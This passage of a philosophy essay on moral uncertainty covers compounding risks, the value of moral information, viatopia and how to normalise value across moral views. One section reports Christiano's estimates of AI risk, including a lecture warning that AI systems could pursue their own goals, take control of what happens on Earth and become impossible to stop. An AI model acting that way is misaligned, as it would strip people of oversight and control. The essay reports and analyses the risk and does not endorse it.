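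Real dangers probably lie in between, because they have common causes. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano observed that an incompetent society is more likely to fail both at solving a problem and at coordinating to avoid it. Suppose a society has an 80 per cent chance of being competent, and that each of 100 dangers has a 1 per cent chance of ruining everything if it is competent and a 46 per cent chance if it isn't. Averaged over both cases, each danger still has a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin. But a competent society has a 0.37 probability of escaping all 100, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. That is about 11,000 times the figure for independent dangers.

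Almost all of this value comes from the case where the society is competent, and in that case removing one danger raises the chance of survival by only about 1 per cent in relative terms. A danger can therefore have a 10 per cent chance of ruining the future but reduce the future's expected value by only about 1 per cent, because it mostly ruins futures that something else would have ruined anyway. Correlation between dangers therefore refutes the claim that 100 of them would leave almost no expected value, but it also supports Christiano's claim that few things can reduce expected value by 10 per cent.

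When there are several ways to succeed, correlation between them makes it more likely that all of them fail. Christiano listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that can avert disaster. AI systems may pose no such problem, ordinary effort may be enough to cope with it, or researchers may work out a solution on paper. Failing that, people may refuse to build AIs that would destroy everything they value. If any one of the four is enough and each fails half the time, independently, they all fail about 6 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, they all fail 50 per cent of the time. Christiano acknowledged this but thought that the saving throws also compensate for one another, since a partial solution on paper leaves less for ordinary effort to do.

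The commenter on Shah's newsletter made a similar point about a single world, arguing that if things can go well in several ways, the more robust ways provide almost all of the expected value. The premise that losses multiply fits moral views on which value is a product of factors, but not those on which success in one respect can make up for failure in another.

### Whether there are many comparable factors

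The exchange about saving is a good test of the premise that the future depends on many factors of similar importance. One participant asked the commenter whether 10 per cent was the expected loss or just a plausible one. The commenter thought one could probably argue for an expected loss of that size, but that it would take a lot of work. They instead made the more modest claim that they would very probably change their allocation of resources by at least 10 per cent if they learned their own true values.

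A change of that size in one's allocation of resources may cause a much smaller loss of value. Suppose that the value of an allocation is √(s × (1 − s)), where s is the share saved, so saving half is ideal. Someone who saves 60 per cent still gets 98 per cent of the maximum. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so moderate mistakes lose little value, but a large mistake, such as saving 90 per cent, yields only 60 per cent of the maximum.

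The commenter's point about control of the universe is stronger, because differences in saving accumulate. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year. The group with the right values spends a tenth of its returns, while the group with the wrong values reinvests everything. The first group's share of the total wealth falls from half to 38 per cent after a century, and to about 8 per cent after five centuries. If the value of the future is proportional to that share, this modest overspending loses 23 per cent of the value in the first century alone. Other factors that affect the future don't shrink this percentage. If there is also a risk of extinction, for instance, the overspending loses 23 per cent of whatever value that risk leaves.

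Christiano could reply that if saving is so important, many other things must be too. Taxes, wars and unlucky investments can all change a group's growth rate by half a percentage point, and if each of them reduced the well-meaning group's share by 23 per cent, it would soon have very little. But these factors affect its rival too. Suppose that nine other factors, each as important as the overspending, favour one group or the other at random. If the well-meaning group saves as much as its rival, its expected share after a century is 50 per cent. If it overspends, it can still expect about 42 per cent, but that one mistake has reduced its expected share by 17 per cent.

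The link Christiano drew between losing 10 per cent on one thing and losing nearly everything does not hold in this toy model. Losses compound towards zero when every factor can only do harm, but if the factors can also help, several of them can be very important and the future can still be worth a good deal.

The model does partly support Christiano, though. With 99 other factors instead of nine, the loss from overspending is only about 7.5 per cent, because overspending less often determines which group comes out ahead. One participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* tentatively suggested something similar. Suppose a person starts with an even split between saving and spending, and each new consideration doubles or halves the ratio. The first consideration moves the share she saves from 50 per cent to 67 or 33. After ten considerations, the ratio will typically be about 9 to 1 one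 way or the other. If she is saving 90 per cent by then, an eleventh consideration moves her only to 95 or 82.

Christiano may well be right that better philosophy about saving would gain less than 10 per cent, if saving is one of a great many things that matter this much. But it doesn't follow that we should give up on a view on which saving matters a lot.

### Christiano's estimates of AI risk

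Christiano used AI as an example of a factor that could reduce the future's value by 10 per cent. In the discussion of nuclear weapons, he put the loss from AI risk at 10 to 20 per cent and called the number very made up. In the AI Impacts interview, he estimated 10 per cent for the narrower problem of AI systems that don't try to do what their makers want, and thought that enough good work could reduce this to 5 per cent. One more person might do a thousandth of that work and so save one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he considered worth the effort. He gave Filan a figure of 10 or 20 per cent.

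Those estimates are now out of date. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that Christiano had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and people would make it safe, but that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), his estimates that month were 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

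In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano went further and spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody could stop them. The transcript, published later that month in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), includes his rough estimate that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano hoped the real chance was much lower, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also said any number was a subjective opinion, since there is no quantitative model and no set of comparable cases to consult.

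A probability of takeover isn't the same quantity as a share of expected value, so one can't compare the new figures directly with the old ones. Still, the compounding argument leaves room for a danger far larger than 10 per cent. A 50 per cent chance that an otherwise normal future is worthless reduces expected value as much as six or seven independent losses of 10 per cent. The argument limits how many losses of this size there can be if the future is to be worth much, but it doesn't show which factors cause them. The presumption that any given factor is minor is therefore weak, and a close look at the factor can easily outweigh it. That should hold for moral factors too, so someone with a good argument that the treatment of animals makes an enormous difference to the value of the future shouldn't drop it just because most factors don't make such a difference.

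### Where value lies and what is probable

Even if robust worlds contain nearly all of the expected value, we may not live in one. A commenter on Rohin Shah's newsletter gave the example of a person falling from a 90-storey building. Most of her expected utility lies in worlds where a net happens to be below her or where beings running a simulation rescue her. If the chance of rescue is one in a million and only survival has value, those worlds contain all of the expected value, but her chance of dying is still 999,999 in a million. The commenter accepted the decision theory but found it much less comforting than the interview had sounded.

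In the table's last row, the robust world has 99.997 per cent of the expected value, but its probability is 50 per cent. Another commenter wanted summaries of the interview to say that Christiano was talking about "value-conditioned probabilities", meaning probabilities weighted by how much value each possibility contains. Someone else objected to using the word "probability" for anything that isn't one. The objection seems right, because these weighted figures are easy to confuse with probabilities, especially in Christiano's interview. He offered the scarcity of large losses as a reason for thinking that AI was less dangerous than others feared. That reasoning works only if the future is likely to contain few large dangers. A future full of dangers would be worth little, but that isn't evidence that we don't face one.

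Our survival so far is also weak evidence that our world is robust. The commenter who described the fall noted that if most dangers come from technologies that people have yet to develop, fragile and robust worlds will be about equally common today. Survival would be good evidence only if the dangers were in the past. In that case, an outside observer who gave even odds to the two kinds of world, and then found one intact after 100 independent dangers, could be 99.997 per cent sure that it was robust.

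One reader thought that the argument required fragile and robust worlds to be equally common. Perhaps most worlds are alike, and either 99.99 per cent are robust or 99.99 per cent are fragile. But if these two hypotheses are equally likely, the first still accounts for nearly all of the expected value, and the reader conceded the point. Even if it were certain that 99.99 per cent of worlds are fragile, the one robust world in 10,000 would provide about 79 per cent of the value.

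It can be sensible to focus on an unlikely case when deciding what to do. The falling woman may as well try to land on her back, since this could help if there is a net and does no harm if there isn't. But she has this reason only because her posture could make a difference if there is a net. If the net were certain to save her in any position, the reason would disappear. Similarly, robust worlds that turn out well whatever anyone does give nobody a reason to act.

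The distinction between value and probability matters just as much for moral views. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a fussy view and an easygoing one. Even if the easygoing view contributes 99.997 per cent of the value she expects, her credence in it should stay at a half. A moral view doesn't become less likely to be true because the world is doing badly by its standards. An eighteenth-century critic of slavery would have been making an elementary mistake if she had begun to doubt that slavery was wrong because abolition looked hopeless. She might still have had a reason to work on something else, but only if nothing she could do would have brought abolition closer.

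## How much a decision can change on each view

A person's choices can matter on a fussy view even if she expects the future to be nearly worthless on that view. Suppose she has two plans. On the fussy view, the first leads to a future worth 0.05 and the second to one worth 0.01. On an easygoing view, the same two futures are worth 0.94 and 0.95. She expects far more value on the easygoing view, but her choice makes four times as much difference on the fussy one. If she gives the two views equal credence and measures value on the same scale for both, she should pick the first plan.

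The argument against brittle views relies on the inference that if the future will probably be worth little on a view, then little is at stake on that view. This is valid if the future will be worth little whatever the decision-maker does, because the gap between two options can't exceed the value of the better one, provided neither is worse than nothing. But the inference fails if the expected value is low only because people will probably choose badly.

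### Futures that are still open

High expected value is no better as a guide to how much a decision can change. In the comments on Rohin Shah's newsletter, one reader pointed out that some worlds might be maximally robust, so that things turn out well whatever their inhabitants do. People deciding how to act should then ignore the possibility that they live in such a world, and act as if they live in a fragile one. The reader also described a world in which a single very risky thing cuts expected value by 10 per cent if the civilisation takes it seriously and by 90 per cent if it doesn't. Perhaps worlds like that should dominate our decisions.

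| World | Value if people do nothing | Value if people act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe whatever people do | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 losses of 10 per cent, one of them preventable | 0.0000266 | 0.0000295 | 0.000003 |
| One danger that costs 90 or 10 per cent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Someone who gave the world with one danger a credence of only 1 in 100, and split the rest evenly between the other two worlds, would still find more than 5,000 times as much at stake in the one-danger world as in the world with 100 losses. An individual can only nudge the probability that a civilisation takes a danger seriously, but that shrinks her influence in both worlds, and the ranking stays the same.

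Another commenter had argued that people should plan for robust worlds because fragile ones will probably end anyway. This advice is reasonable only for robust worlds that still need some help.

How influence varies with the odds of success depends on what effort buys. Let a future be worth V if things go well and nothing if they don't, and let p be the chance that they go well. Effort that removes a fixed share of the chance of failure gains most when failure is nearly certain. Effort that raises the chance of success by a fixed proportion gains most when success is already likely. Often it is hard both to rescue a hopeless cause and to improve on a near-certainty. An S-shaped logistic curve has both features, and on that curve a small extra effort e gains about

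V × p × (1 − p) × e

The multiplier p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. For the same V, a future with a 99 per cent chance of going well therefore has 99 times the expected value of one with a 1 per cent chance, but the same influence. Influence is greatest when the outcome could be very good and is still uncertain. The p × (1 − p) curve is an assumption. V also matters, so a one-in-ten chance of a superb future can deserve more effort than an even chance of a mediocre one.

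### One flaw among many

On a brittle view, the value of the future is a product of many factors. If V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, and someone raises xᵢ by Δxᵢ while the other factors stay the same, then

ΔV = V × (Δxᵢ ÷ xᵢ)

The gain from raising one factor is the value of the whole future, V, times the proportional rise in that factor. If the other factors have already brought V close to zero, even a large rise in that factor achieves very little.

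With 100 factors at 0.9, V is 0.0000266. Raising one factor to 1 increases V by a ninth, or about 0.000003. On a robust view that puts the future at 0.5, a 0.1 per cent improvement gains 0.0005, about 170 times as much. Someone with equal credence in both views, and a common scale for them, should prefer the 0.1 per cent improvement, even though it is barely noticeable and perfecting the factor would solve a problem completely.

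There is a reason to give the brittle view less weight here, and influence already accounts for it. Weighting the views by expected value would exaggerate the difference, because the future is worth about 19,000 times as much on the robust view, but influence is only about 170 times as great. The two ratios differ because the same effort improves the future by 11 per cent on the brittle view and by 0.1 per cent on the robust view.

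The result also depends on the number of factors. With n factors at 0.9, raising one of them to 1 gains 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. That is 0.039 with ten factors and 0.00057 with fifty, so at fifty the brittle view still has slightly more influence than the robust one.

Some factors may also be worse than others. Suppose that five of a future's six factors score 0.93 and the other scores 0.03. The future is worth about 0.021, but perfecting the bad factor would raise that to about 0.70. If someone knows what the flaw is and can do something about it, a view on which the future looks nearly worthless can influence her decision more than any other view in her mixture.

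MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, does a similar calculation with two factors: the chance that humanity survives this century without a catastrophe, which he thinks is above 0.8, and the value of the future if it does, which he thinks is below 0.1. At exactly 0.8 and 0.1, making survival certain would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

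These figures assume that each problem is solved completely. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his perspective is tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort can make. The product model suggests why tractability might be low. If the value of a surviving future is itself a product of dozens of factors, solving one problem can't raise it from 0.1 to 1.

Correlation between the two factors also matters. MacAskill credits Trammell with observing that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated or vulnerable, so its future will probably be worse than average. Suppose half of all possible societies are careful, certain to survive and heading for a future worth 0.15. The other half are careless and survive 60 per cent of the time, with a future worth 0.05 if they do. The overall probability of survival is 0.8, and the average surviving future is worth 0.1125.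 Multiplying that average by the 0.2 risk gives an apparent gain of 0.0225 from removing the risk, but the actual gain would be 0.01, because every society saved would be a careless one.

The chances of surviving dangers that recur over time also multiply. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, is less valuable when the risk is high, contrary to what most people would expect. For example, suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and is worth 1 if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, or (1 − r) ÷ r. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1 ÷ r, a gain of exactly 1 whatever r is. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20 per cent therefore has to remove twenty times as much risk as an optimist who puts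 it at 1 per cent to gain the same one century of value.

The pessimist's calculation changes greatly if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent now and 0.1 per cent in every later century, removing this century's risk gains 0.2 ÷ 0.001, or 200 centuries. The pessimist's world, with its long series of losses, would become much more like the newsletter reader's world, with one big danger. Thorstad thinks it is questionable to assume that the danger is temporary.

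### Fixing many things at once

Because the factors multiply, solving one problem makes the next more worth solving. On the view with 100 factors, perfecting the first gains 0.000003, while perfecting the last, once the other 99 are perfect, gains 0.1.

| Change on the brittle view | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|
| Perfecting one factor | 0.000003 |
| Perfecting ten factors | 0.00005 |
| Perfecting fifty factors | 0.005 |
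| Raising every factor from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.006 |
| A 1 per cent chance of perfecting every factor | 0.01 |

A 1 per cent chance of perfecting everything is worth 20 times as much as the 0.0005 improvement on the robust view, so the ranking of the two views reverses. At a chance of 1 in 2,000, the two would be worth the same.

Working through a list of flaws one by one is unlikely to give anyone even a 1 per cent chance of fixing them all. With 100 independent problems, that would take a success rate of about 95.5 per cent on each. On a brittle view, people therefore have little reason to work on one isolated flaw unless they expect others to deal with the rest, but they have strong reason to look for a common cause that would improve many factors together. One contributor to the newsletter discussion thought that no decision should be dominated by a hugely conjunctive event, one that requires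 many separate things to happen. That is sound advice about the list, but it counts for less against a common cause, which may need only one thing to go right.

Power is an obvious common cause. Someone who is sure that her values are right might try to fix every factor by taking control of as much of the future as she can. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers this strategy in a scenario where people with different preferences would hardly ever agree, however well they reflected. She starts with a billionth of all power, and the future is on track for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all of it. A lifetime of successful power-seeking multiplies her power by 100 and raises the future's value to a millionth of what it would be if she had all the power.

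In the other scenario, a fair share of humans, AIs and aliens would come to accept the correct moral view under good conditions, and would act on it. Suppose that the chance of survival is then 80 per cent and a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best one. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 also gains a millionth of the best future's value, and a person who devotes her life to the problem can plausibly raise it by more. Forethought concludes that people should act much more on the assumption that they are in the scenario with wide agreement, because the best actions there have more impact.

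An uncomfortable exception is someone who can enormously multiply her own power. If she could get a thousandth of all power, the same arithmetic would give her a hundredth of the achievable value in the scenario without agreement, thousands of times more than the ordinary power-seeker gains. But the calculation uses her own values to measure the result. Her plan is among the most brittle because, if those values are wrong, she has fixed every factor in the wrong place.

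### What moral information is worth

Finding out what matters is a less alarming way to improve many things at once. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience, that ought to change a person's credence in some fundamental moral claim. They value it as decision theorists value a weather forecast, by taking the expected value of the best choice with the information and subtracting the expected value of the best choice without it. Information that couldn't change the choice is worth nothing by this measure.

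Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give. A malaria charity can provide an extra year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. For the same $100, a campaign against caged egg production can move 3,800 hens out of cages for about a year each. The foundation's leader is 99 per cent sure that moving the hens has no value. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that each hen moved is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life, which would make the campaign 38 times as good as the malaria charity. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, less than the malaria charity's 100,000.

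If she could learn the truth for certain, she would have a 1 per cent chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. Perfect information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the charity's price, and imperfect information is worth less. If she had to pay for perfect information out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27 per cent of the money on it.

| Chance that the philosophical arguments point the right way | Value of consulting them | Most she should pay from a fixed budget |
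|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million | 27% |
| 90% | $2.3 million | 19% |
| 75% | $0.3 million | 3% |
| 70% | nothing | nothing |

The value falls so fast because her initial credence is so low. At 90 per cent reliability, a verdict in favour of the hens would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve, but it would still raise her credence to 8.3 per cent, which is enough to justify switching. Below a reliability of about 73 per cent, no verdict would lead her to change the grant.

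The same method works for the donor with credences of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, who is choosing between brittle Plan B and robust Plan R. If she knew which view was right, she would choose B on View 1 and R on the others, and her expected value would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88. Without that knowledge, the highest expected value she can get is 0.715. Moral information is therefore worth up to the difference, 0.165, to her, which equals the combined decision weight of the two views she overrules when she picks Plan B. She should be willing to give up almost 19 per cent of her resources to get it.

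If Plan R had scored 0.99 on every view, the information would have been worth only 0.007. If she had been choosing between three futures, each perfect on one view and worthless on the other two, the information would have been worth 0.3 at her credences and two-thirds at equal credences. Robust plans and moral information are to some extent substitutes. People need to know which view is right mainly when they have no plan that does well on all of them, which is usually the case on fussy views.

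MacAskill and colleagues also apply the method to careers. Sophie could save 100 lives by working for a charity abroad, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally. On these figures she should become a lawyer. But she should also be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics, if she would then know for certain which view is right.

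That is an upper limit, and she might learn most of what she needs in two or three years. She may also lose more by delaying than the calculation allows for, since people tend to do their most valuable work late in their careers and some careers are closed to those who start late. Tarsney raised a deeper worry that people who change their moral views after studying philosophy may just be overreacting to the latest argument. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that conformity and self-interest also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both points seem true, but neither helps much to establish whether a year of moral philosophy is nearer to 90 per cent reliable or to 70. In the foundation's case, the figure is $2.3 million at 90 per cent and zero at 70.

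### Keeping options open

Moral information is useful only to people who can still act on it. Keeping options open is valuable when people may learn something before they have to decide, so there is a case for delaying irreversible choices until society understands more. MacAskill and Ord have promoted a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and people debate what the most flourishing society would be.

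MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which he sets out in *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim*. Viatopia is a stage from which society is likely to go on to a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be like. He compares a society at this stage to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her choices open. Utopians, by contrast, choose a final destination, and later generations have usually found their choices appalling. MacAskill also contrasts viatopia with protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism won't help people decide which problems to put first when many arise at once, as he expects if AI far surpasses human ability.

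MacAskill describes viatopia by borrowing John Rawls's term "primary goods", which means things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win out over time.

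Brittle views favour common causes such as viatopia, because a society that could work out what matters and act on it might improve every factor. Viatopia also appeals to people with other views, since they can all use safety and knowledge. One reader of the essay pointed out that protopians also want most of the things on the list, and asked for examples where viatopians would act differently. If the two groups mostly agree, the case for these goods doesn't depend on fussy views, which makes it more robust.

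The same reader proposed that well-regulated markets might be enough, since they let the future emerge without anyone designing it. Another reader replied that the theorems of welfare economics don't show that markets maximise social welfare. Without market failures, markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but that outcome could include a wonderful life for one person and misery for eight billion. Reaching a good outcome may take radical redistribution, and people can't decide how much to redistribute without some view about what is good.

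### Whether reflection is a safe plan

With three fussy views, a period of open debate is an attractive plan if it has an even chance of finding the right one, whichever that is. But debate may be much more likely to discover some truths than others. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the near-best future if View 1 is right, 50 per cent if View 2 is right and 5 per cent if View 3 is right, perhaps because accepting View 3 would mean giving up something people enjoy. At equal credences, debate still has an expected value of 0.45, compared with 0.33 for picking a view, though it is close to worthless if View 3 is right. At the donor's credences, debate is worth about 0.64, less than the 0.7 she would get by committing to View 1 straight away.

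The goods on MacAskill's list are also not neutral between moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some conservative and religious views, technological progress could keep undermining virtuous or spiritually enlightened ways of life. Waiting has drawbacks too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live miserable lives every year, so on a view that gives animals great weight, a few centuries of discussion could be a disaster if farming continued in the meantime.

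The remark that there is often "no safe option" also applies to reflection. A society might keep values typical of the early twenty-first century and miss the progress that sustained thought would have brought, or its values might drift until they were worthless. A rule that prevents one of these mistakes can make the other more likely.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, doubts that anyone knows how to set up good reflection. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so asking for a society in which better arguments win doesn't settle how to identify them. Dai also thinks most people lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. Moral opinions are partly a way of competing for status, and people rarely admit this because admitting it lowers their own status.

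Dai doesn't expect AI to make the plan work. Training works best with plentiful data or quick feedback, and philosophy has little of either. AI systems might therefore become better at producing persuasive arguments than at finding correct ones. To Dai, a solution seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical reasoning works and what makes it succeed) that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

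This is a demanding standard. One critic suggested that Dai may be confusing uncertainty about a problem that has an objective answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning, which no breakthrough would resolve. Another wanted work on metaphilosophy to be one part of a wider portfolio and to aim for much less than establishing the truth about everything. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether a good future needs philosophical agreement at all or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Courts and legislatures already manage without agreement on every question, although they have also upheld slavery.

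Dai's objections count heavily against anyone who promises that reflection will succeed, but less against someone who only wants to improve the odds. This is because, on a brittle view with 100 factors, even a 1 per cent chance of complete success is worth a great deal, and there is almost nothing to lose if reflection goes wrong.

On a robust view, the future has a lot of value that a bad decision could destroy. Suppose a programme of moral reform has a 1 per cent chance of perfecting every factor on the brittle view, and a 5 per cent chance of producing an overbearing society that loses half the value of a future worth 0.5 on the robust view. The expected gain on the brittle view is 0.01, and the expected loss on the robust view is 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. If both views have equal credence and the same scale, the programme does slightly more harm than good in expectation. Making its early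 steps temporary and easy to reverse could cut the risk of harm to below 4 per cent, which would make the programme worth trying. Even without those safeguards, it would be worth trying if a unit of value on the brittle view counted for more than 1.25 times as much as a unit on the robust view.

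## Comparing the stakes of different moral views

Whether the programme of moral reform is worth trying depends on how a unit of value on the brittle view compares with one on the robust view, and this isn't determined by either view. If a moral view ranks gambles as well as outcomes, its ranking determines the relative sizes of differences in value on that view, but not how large they are compared with differences on another view.

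### Why a ranking has no scale

If a function v represents a view, then k × v + c represents it equally well, for any positive k and any c. Suppose three plans score 0, 4 and 10. Multiplying by 1,000 and adding 7 gives 7, 4,007 and 10,007. The order is the same, and the middle plan is still four-tenths of the way from the worst to the best, so every choice between gambles is the same too. The change makes no difference to the decisions of someone certain of this view, but it multiplies the view's decision weight by a thousand for someone who combines it with other views.

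Using something two moral views agree about as a common measure can produce more than one exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Both imply that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so we might treat saving one person as equally valuable on both. Suppose a drug gives each patient nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the patients are 16, saving one adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16, or 1, for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian units.

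Stipulating an exchange rate between moral views can have absurd results. Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. Anyone who gives the total view more than about one chance in 12 billion of being right would then have to support the policy. Hedden argues that no other rate solves the problem, because one view will swamp the other for either small or large increases in population.

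### The scale behind the discount

The case for giving brittle views less weight has relied on stipulating that the best future has a value of 1 on each view. On that scale, perfecting one of 100 factors gained 0.000003 on the brittle view, and a slight improvement gained 0.0005 on the robust view. The robust view had about 170 times as much influence only because of this choice of scale.

Suppose instead that the views agree about how much better common-sense utopia is than extinction. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative figures, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. If those two amounts are equal, one unit on the unbounded view is worth 8,000 units on the bounded view. If the view with 100 factors is also unbounded, its gain of 0.000003 becomes about 0.024, which is 47 times the gain on the robust view, even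 though the factors and the chance of fixing them haven't changed.

### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through a larger example with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one-third. The first has no limit on how good or bad things can get, the second has a limit on both, and the third has a limit only on how good things can get.

| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
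|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. For simplicity, let eutopia be the best feasible future and dystopia the worst.

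The safety-focused option is worth 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.77 on each of the others, for an average of 0.53. The upside-focused option is worth 0.6 on the unbounded view and on the view with both limits. On the remaining view it is worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −999.3, which makes its average about −333. If we drop that view and split the credence evenly between the other two, the upside-focused option has the higher average, at 0.6 compared with 0.41 for the safety-focused option.

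So one view decides the matter because of a single entry in the table, the −10,000 it assigns to dystopia. With all three views included, the upside-focused option would draw level only if the chance of dystopia fell from 10 per cent to about one in 20,000, assuming the chance of extinction rose by the same amount. The safety-focused option would still win if the entry were −4 instead of −10,000.

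The table puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three views, which makes the gap between those two outcomes equal on each view. This is one choice of normalisation, a rule for scaling different views so that their values can be added. Range normalisation instead makes the gap between the worst and best futures equal. Variance normalisation makes the typical spread of value equal, so it needs a prior, here a set of weights for the possible futures. A pairwise approach links views two at a time, using something that both agree about.

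| What all the views share | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from the worst future to the best | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Gap from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation, with equal weight on the four futures | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pairwise links | 167 | 1,667 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The upside-focused option does better in every row except the top one. The result in the standard deviation row is sensitive to assumptions, though. With their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that variance normalisation makes the two options almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead. Putting a quarter of the weight on dystopia gives the third view a very large spread, and dividing by that spread reduces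 how much the view counts against the upside-focused option. If dystopia had a weight of 1 per cent, the view would count against that option more than four times as much.

### The objection from cosmology

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three normalisations that use extinction, the best future and the worst future as fixed points. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far bigger than they had thought, and the part we could affect turned out to be over a billion times larger. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future must still score 1, the score for saving a million lives must fall to less than a billionth of what it was. On a bounded view, that score would hardly change. Someone who learned the news would therefore have to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in any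 decision about saving lives, because she had discovered that more was at stake according to that view.

This is a strong objection, and it also counts against the claim that robust views should dominate, which relied on the same fixed points. One could avoid it by setting the scales before learning how large the universe is. Variance normalisation can do this if the prior is fixed in advance. The pairwise approach avoids the problem altogether because it ties the units to particular goods and harms, whatever the size of the universe.

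Moorhouse and MacAskill's version of the pairwise approach gives harms the same value on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above. Both views count suffering in proportion to its amount, and they rank options the same way whenever only harms are at stake. The approach also makes the distance from zero to the upper limit the same on the two bounded views, since any reason for setting the limit at a certain point applies equally to both. These links multiply the unbounded view's scale by 10,000. The upside-focused option is then worth 6,000 on that view, which outweighs the −999.3 on the view that gives dystopia the most weight.

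The size of the multiplier depends on which link one uses. Linking through common-sense utopia gave 8,000, which is close to 10,000 only because of the illustrative figures. A fully settled universe has roughly 10²² times the resources of one star system, so on a strictly linear view common-sense utopia should be worth something like 10⁻²², and the multiplier would be nearer to 10²². Both links are reasonable, but their multipliers would then differ by a factor of about 10¹⁸.

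Moorhouse and MacAskill find such comparisons very thorny and don't want to push a strong conclusion, but they think that on the most plausible approaches, statistical or not, the gap between extinction and the best future should be larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. The unbounded view should therefore have more influence on decisions, at least when every option is better than extinction. Since unbounded views are fussy, the fairest way to handle the uncertainty is then fussy too. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of Christiano's remark that the less brittle parts of a mixture should dominate.

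The two positions concern different factors in decision weight. Christiano argues that a person has little influence on how well things go by a view's standards when so much else will go wrong, and he can be right about that even if the view has a very large scale. But if a unit on the fussy view may count for 8,000 units on an easygoing one, or for 10²², showing that influence is a few hundred times smaller doesn't settle which view should get more weight.

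### Equal say

Variance normalisation appeals to people who want a compromise. It divides each view's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose that on a fussy view the future has a 0.001 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The standard deviation is √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.032. On an easygoing view where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it is 0.289. If a decision gains 0.0001 on the fussy view and 0.001 on the easygoing one, the easygoing view has ten times the influence before normalisation. After division the gains are 0.0032 and 0.0035, so it has only about 1.1 times the influence.

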